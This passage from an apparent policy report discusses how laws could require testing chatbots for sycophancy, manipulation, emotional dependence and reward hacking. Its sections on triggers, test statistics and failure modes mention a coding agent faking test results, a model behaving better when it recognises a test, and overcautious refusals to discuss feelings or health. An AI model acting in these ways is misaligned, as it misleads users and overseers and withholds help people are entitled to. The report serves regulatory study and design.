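| Sycophancy | Minor | New York S9051B from January 2027; California SB 1119 from July 2027 | AI Act Article 5(1)(b), in extreme cases | New York does not define flattery; California requires only reasonable measures |
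| Sycophancy | Adult | New York S9051B, if the operator has not checked the user's age; consumer law, if the company made false claims | AI Act Article 5(1)(a), in extreme cases; consumer law | Outside New York, no general duty not to flatter |
| Manipulation | Minor | Most companion chatbot laws; New York S9051B for secrecy and isolation; consumer law | AI Act Article 5(1)(b); consumer law | Proving significant harm under the AI Act |
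| Manipulation | Adult | Consumer law; negligence or product liability after an injury | AI Act Article 5(1)(a); consumer law | Proving a manipulative technique and the harm it caused |
| Emotional dependence | Minor | California SB 1119 from July 2027; several other companion chatbot laws; New York S9051B for simulated relationships | AI Act Article 5(1)(b); the KIDS Act, if adopted | Separating dependence from ordinary attachment |
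| Emotional dependence | Adult | Negligence or product liability after an injury; consumer law | Product liability for a diagnosed psychological injury; AI Act Article 5(1)(a) | Proving that the chatbot caused the condition |

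## Writing a requirement that does not depend on capability

Outside New York, no American law clearly prohibits companies from flattering adults, and no frontier regime requires them to measure whether their models do. Legislators could close that gap by adding propensities to the frontier rules or by writing a separate requirement, though some serious people think either would be a mistake.

### Whether to write one

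Supporters of narrow frontier rules want regulators to prioritise the most dangerous systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that regulating too many models will draw scarce government experts away from those systems. A longer list of harms would have the same effect. The workload is growing anyway, since *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2028. Reviewing each for four more behaviours would mean 660 extra reviews.

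This is a good reason to keep flattery out of a bioweapons review, but a consumer regulator with different staff could handle flattery. Dan Jurafsky, a Stanford linguist who worked on the *Science* experiments about flattery, goes further and calls sycophancy "a safety issue, and like other safety issues, it needs regulation and oversight" (quoted in HumanXAI, 2026).

Critics also object that nobody has agreed on what to measure. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) finds no clear line between sycophancy and personalisation, and *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites criticism that existing measures often mix distinct behaviours. Ambrose, who lists "scapegoating" sycophancy among the mistakes policymakers should avoid, points out that one user may find "please" and "thank you" polite while another finds them sycophantic.

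Frontier rules are often vague too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Rejecting a requirement because it is vague would mean rejecting most of these frameworks as well.

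Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reject Anthropic's reason for leaving persuasion out of its earlier policy. They argue that poor understanding of a risk should lead to a wide estimate of it rather than an omission. Their argument is about catastrophic persuasion and is weaker for flattery, where waiting a year for better tests would do less harm. It still supports requiring companies to measure flattery now, even if a pass mark has to be set later.

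A third objection is that ordinary law can deal with everyday harms. It can deal with many of them, but usually only after someone has been harmed. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) reports that 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies in December 2025 to demand better safeguards. They asked for safety tests, recall policies and outside audits of chatbots, according to Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs*. The attorneys general cited existing criminal laws but had to ask for the tests and audits, which suggests that no statute plainly required them.

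Georgetown Law (2025) proposes recalls and separating safety decisions from revenue targets. It considers companies unlikely to adopt such measures voluntarily, because the measures may conflict with how they make money. As a partial counterexample, OpenAI quickly withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, although the withdrawal followed a public outcry.

The cost to small developers is a more practical worry. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill, HB 1709, under which a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm decided who saw the advertisement. A rule on chatbot behaviour can avoid this by applying only to the company that offers the chatbot, not to its customers.

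Testing itself need not cost much. For example, 3,000 simulated conversations of 20,000 tokens each, including the simulated user and the model judge, would cost $300 at $5 per million tokens. Having people check 300 of the conversations, at ten minutes each, would take 50 hours. A company with five employees would notice that expense but could probably afford it, especially if a public body supplied the test.

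Finally, many users like agreeable chatbots. Ambrose argues that removing sycophancy would defeat the purpose of using them, and prefers to let users and parents adjust the tone. Letting people choose the tone is reasonable, but people who choose a warm persona haven't agreed to false medical reassurance. Cheng and colleagues also found that flattery won users' trust while making them less willing to repair a quarrel. Ambrose cites Anthropic research that found only 9% of its chatbot's answers were sycophantic. At that rate, a service that gave ten million answers a week would give 900,000 sycophantic ones.

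On balance, a separate requirement seems better than an extension of the frontier rules. It would leave the bioweapons thresholds unchanged, and it could cover small companion apps that no frontier rule does. Extending the frontier rules might also achieve little. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* notes that no current law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, so adding sycophancy to a law like California's SB 53 would mostly require companies to describe what they do about it.

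### Choosing a trigger

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends choosing a trigger that matches the purpose of the rule. It then suggests checking when the trigger's value can be known, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. Outside verification matters because companies that decide for themselves whether a law covers them often conclude that it doesn't. The report says this happened with an earlier AI law in New York.

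Three products can serve as examples. The first is a general assistant with about as many users as ChatGPT. The second is a companion app with 60,000 monthly users, which a small company built on an open model. The third is a coding agent with two million users, from a company that spends $200 million a year on AI research.

| Trigger | Large assistant | Small companion app | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
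| More than 45 million monthly users in the EU | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| Sustained emotional interaction | Unclear | Covered | Missed |
| Users under 18 | Covered for minors | Covered for minors | Mostly missed |
| More than $1 billion a year spent on AI research | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| A change to the model, its standing instructions or its memory | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The number of users can trigger a requirement, as it already does under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that on 31 August 2026 the European Commission made ChatGPT the first chatbot subject to the Act's strictest rules. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* reports that it has 159 million monthly users in the EU,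 three and a half times the threshold for those rules.

According to Euronext, OpenAI has four months to comply with duties that include reducing negative effects on minors and on users' physical and mental wellbeing. Those duties could cover dependence without any test of capability. But the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, so OpenAI might argue that the duties don't extend to personal conversations, such as one about a break-up.

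User numbers measure total harm well, but they are a poor guide to the danger each user faces. They are also unavailable until after a new product's release.

*Type of use.* China's rules on human-like AI combine a trigger based on type of use with other triggers. The rules came into force on 15 July, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The law firm Han Kun (2026) explains that they cover services offering sustained emotional interaction, but not ordinary customer service, question-answering or work assistants. The final rules keep the draft's user thresholds, but a covered provider must also assess safety when it launches the service and when new technology changes it significantly. The small companion app would therefore need an assessment at launch, even though it has fewer than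 100,000 monthly users.

Ambrose wants the law to treat companions and general assistants differently, since a retailer's chatbot poses little risk of dependence. This distinction is hard to apply to a general assistant that helps with spreadsheets but may also serve as a confidant. A fair compromise would base the requirement on what the product does, such as remembering personal conversations, rather than on how the company advertises it.

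A requirement triggered by *the user's age* protects children, for whom the political case is easiest, but somebody has to know users' ages. Ambrose proposes that parents set a "child flag" once on a device, which apps would then have to check. That is less intrusive than checking everybody's identity, but it fails when parents don't set the flag. An age trigger also wouldn't protect an adult in a manic episode or a customer whose coding agent fakes its test results.

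Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies based on their size instead of regulating models, and offer $1 billion of annual spending on AI research as an illustrative trigger. They argue that models change too quickly for a fixed definition, and that calculating training compute raises questions such as whether to count failed runs. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, matched or beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly fell below the compute threshold in California's vetoed bill SB 1047.

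The California report partly disagrees, warning that general measures of company size, such as headcount, can miss influential small developers like DeepSeek and catch large firms that are only experimenting with AI. A trigger based on AI research spending would exclude those large firms but could still miss the small developers. It would be a bad trigger on its own for the behaviours discussed here, because a companion app with a tiny research budget can still harm its users.

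*A change in behaviour* is the only trigger that would have caught the GPT-4o update for the right reason. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if discovering a dangerous property brings a developer under regulation, the developer has a reason not to look for it. A rule that applied only after a company measured a rise in flattery would reward companies for not checking.

The solution is to start the duty whenever the company changes the product, regardless of what the change does. The requirement also needs to define "version", because *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that models may soon learn continuously after release. A drafter could require a test after each deliberate change and at fixed intervals, perhaps every three months.

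The best design probably uses several triggers, each for a different purpose. The type of use determines which behaviours a company must test, a change or a date determines when it must test them, and the number of users determines how much evidence it must collect. None of these triggers depends on whether the model could help make a weapon.

### Choosing a form

**A maximum failure rate** is the easiest requirement to understand. The California report mentions an American limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products. A chatbot could have a similar limit, such as one harmful reply in 10,000 conversations. But two competent laboratories will agree much more closely on how much lead is in a toy than on how much a chatbot flatters its users, so the law would also have to specify which conversations to test, who or what judges them, and what counts as a failure.

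AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, shows how this might work. It gives its top grade only to systems that break its rules in fewer than 0.1% of responses. Lower grades depend on how a system compares with reference models. The original version, released in December 2024, covers suicide and self-harm but not sycophancy, dependence or reward hacking. As of early December 2026, no standards body appears to have set a pass mark for those three behaviours.

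**A ban on getting worse** removes the need to decide how much flattery is acceptable. The developer runs the same test on the old and new versions and holds back the new one if it does significantly worse. Detecting small changes takes large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the flattery rate from 5% to 6%, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 6,400 independent conversations with each version. Using the same prompts for both can reduce that number.

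Small declines can also add up. If the rule lets each update worsen the rate by one percentage point, a model that starts at 5% could reach 10% after five updates, the number of major updates GPT-4o received in its first year. The rule should therefore compare each version with a fixed reference version as well as with the last one. Using competitors' models as the reference would be risky because standards could weaken across the industry, as Stelling and colleagues warn about frontier frameworks.

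A requirement can also compare a model with people. Utah's HB 452, a law on mental-health chatbots, refers to testing that a chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. Ambrose praises this standard while opposing rules on sycophancy, so even a critic of such rules can accept a behavioural test for a narrow use. The standard would be hard to apply to a companion app, because there is no agreement on what kind of person a companion should resemble.

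**A duty to test and publish** lets the company decide whether to release the model. It suits behaviours that are not yet measured well, because it produces the evidence that a later limit would need. In the United States, it may also be more likely to survive a legal challenge than a ban on flattery. The California report explains that disclosure rules are more likely to survive a free-speech challenge if the information is factual and uncontroversial and the burden is modest. A company might still argue that a sycophancy score is not a fact. The main weakness is that a company that can choose its own test will choose one it does well on.

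**A written behaviour specification** describes how a company wants its model to behave, so that outsiders can compare the description with the product. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, explains that the EU Code requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to set out the model's principles and system prompt, how the model should rank conflicting instructions, and which topics it should refuse. Chan reads the Code as requiring the system prompt for each of the provider's own products.

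Chan suggests ways to check for omissions. If a company tests for sycophancy, for instance, it presumably intends its model not to be sycophantic, so a regulator can ask why the specification doesn't mention sycophancy. Regulators can also compare the system prompts they receive with ones that outsiders have extracted from the product. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) already grades companies on whether they publish such specifications.

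A specification gives everyone a standard for judging whether a behaviour is a fault. OpenAI's specification already included an instruction not to be sycophantic when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Chan cites the rollback as a case of a company correcting a departure from its specification, but the specification didn't prevent the release. A company that makes AI companions could also write a permissive specification, promising a character who "misses you when you're gone", and follow it perfectly, so the law would need to set some minimum content for specifications.

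**A safety case** is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues list three usual arguments: the model lacks the dangerous ability, safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt the harmful action. A developer can't use the first argument for flattery, because any working chatbot can flatter. The developer would have to show that its safeguards catch harmful replies or that the model rarely produces them.

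With this form, a coding company can explain why its hidden tests resemble customers' work, which no standard score could show. But it requires a regulator with the time and skill to find flaws in a long argument. That effort seems justified for a large assistant, while a standard test would suit a small companion app better.

A requirement for companion chatbots and general assistants could combine several of these forms:

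1. The provider tests each new version before release, and at least every three months. A change to the model, its system prompt or its memory creates a new version. An urgent safety fix may go out first if the provider tests it within seven days.
2. A public body supplies the test conversations and keeps at least half of them secret. They include long conversations and simulated vulnerable users.
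3. The provider may not release a version unless the tests show, with 95% confidence, that severe failures occur in fewer than 0.1% of conversations, both overall and for each vulnerable group.
4. The provider may not release a version that does significantly worse on any tested behaviour than the last version or a fixed reference version.
5. The provider publishes every result, including those of failed attempts.
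6. After release, the provider scores a random sample of real conversations each month and reports serious incidents.

The exception for urgent fixes matters because a sensible rule would not have delayed OpenAI's first response to the flattering GPT-4o, a late-night change to its system prompt. For a coding agent, programming tasks with faulty or hidden tests would replace the test conversations. The 0.1% limit is a policy choice, and legislators should know what it does and doesn't guarantee.

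### What 3,000 clean tests prove

The 3/n limit for n clean tests follows from a short calculation. If a model has a true failure rate p, the chance that it gets through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no failures in 3,000 tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. Even a rate that low could mean many failures across a large user base. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. The table shows how many failures a test with no failures could still allow if each user had one relevant conversation a week.

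| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a week still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 8 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 800,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 80,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 800 |

These are upper limits, and the true numbers may be far lower. For an app with 60,000 conversations a week, the same 3,000 tests would give an upper limit of about 60 failures a week. A tester would need 40 million clean tests to reach the same limit for the large assistant. Testing before release can therefore provide most of the evidence for a small product but only part of it for a very large one.

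Requiring zero failures can also reject models that meet the standard. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. A rule that allowed up to 20 failures in 30,000 tests would give at least the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1%, and this model would pass 92% of the time. The extra tests cost more, but they make it less likely that the developer will have to fix a model that already meets the standard.

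All of these figures assume independent conversations and a judge that catches every failure. If the tester reuses prompts as heavily as Keough did in his study of Gemini models, 3,000 responses may be equivalent to fewer than 600 independent ones, which raises the limit to about 0.5%. If the judge also misses a third of failures, the limit rises to about 0.75%.

### When the test differs from real use

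The calculation has a deeper problem, because the limit applies only to conversations like those in the test. Suppose the test contains only short conversations, and the model never fails in them. In real use, 1% of conversations are very long, and the model fails in 5% of those:

0.99 × 0% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.05%

For 800 million conversations a week, that is 400,000 failures, and running the same test a million more times wouldn't reveal any of them. A benchmark that deliberately selects hard cases can instead overestimate the failure rate. If a model recognises a test and behaves better during it, that adds a further error that no sample size can correct.

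Monitoring after release has to cover what the test misses. The provider should mainly score a random sample of real conversations in the same way as the test, with identifying details removed. If it scores 100,000 conversations a week and the failure rate is 0.05%, it will find about 50 failures a week, give or take 14. A jump to 100 after an update would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The provider should also take extra samples of long conversations and of accounts that belong to minors, since a random sample will contain few of them.

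Some harms, such as a user's withdrawal from friends, never appear in a transcript, so the regulator also needs reports from outside the company. The California report favours mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. It would begin with a short, tightly defined list of harms so that trivial complaints don't bury serious ones. It also warns that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as with bad reactions to vaccines. A low number of reports is therefore weak evidence of safety.

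The duty to monitor should fall on whoever runs the service, because the developer of an open model usually can't see what people do with it, while the maker of a companion app can. The requirement should also specify what happens when monitoring finds a problem. The attorneys general and Georgetown Law both suggest recall procedures, which for a chatbot could mean returning to the previous version within a day or two.

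### How a requirement fails

A provider can improve its score by training on conversations that resemble the test, without changing how the model treats real users. It can also retake the test until the model passes. A model with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure, but if the provider may draw a fresh sample ten times and report the best result, the chance rises to 40%. The draft therefore requires the provider to publish failed attempts.

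A model trained to the test fails more often on secret conversations than on published ones. If it fails 1% of the published conversations and 6% of the secret ones, the published score is no longer useful. Changing the judge can reveal the same problem, because a model may have learned to satisfy one particular judge. The public body would have to replace the secret conversations regularly, since each run through a commercial model can expose them to its developer.

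*A limit on total failures can let severe ones through.* Suppose two models are each tested in 10,000 conversations, with a limit of 0.6%, or 60 failures. One fails 90 times, always by praising mediocre writing. The other fails 50 times, and in ten of those it encourages a suicidal user to keep a plan secret. The first model exceeds the limit and the second passes, although almost anyone would rather release the first.

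Separate limits for severe failures prevent this if clinicians help decide what counts as severe. The warning signs are that reports of serious incidents keep arriving while the published score stays flat, or that failures cluster in one group of users. A regulator who receives only an average will see neither, so the provider should give the regulator the failed conversations.

*Reducing one behaviour can increase another.* A model that contradicts everybody can pass a crude sycophancy test, and one that refuses to discuss feelings can pass a test for dependence while leaving a distressed user with nobody to talk to at night. Ambrose fears that vague duties to prevent harm could cause this kind of overcorrection, leading companies to block useful information about mental health, eating disorders or sexuality.

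Developers should test each behaviour together with its opposite to avoid overcorrecting. A sycophancy test should include users who are right, a dependence test should check that the model still responds kindly and suggests help, and a reward hacking test should include ordinary tasks that the agent ought to finish. If sycophancy falls from 8% to 2% while wrongful contradiction rises from 3% to 12%, the developer has replaced one fault with another. After release, overcorrection might appear as more abandoned conversations about health, more users rephrasing a question that the model refused, or more people moving to an app that the rule doesn't cover.
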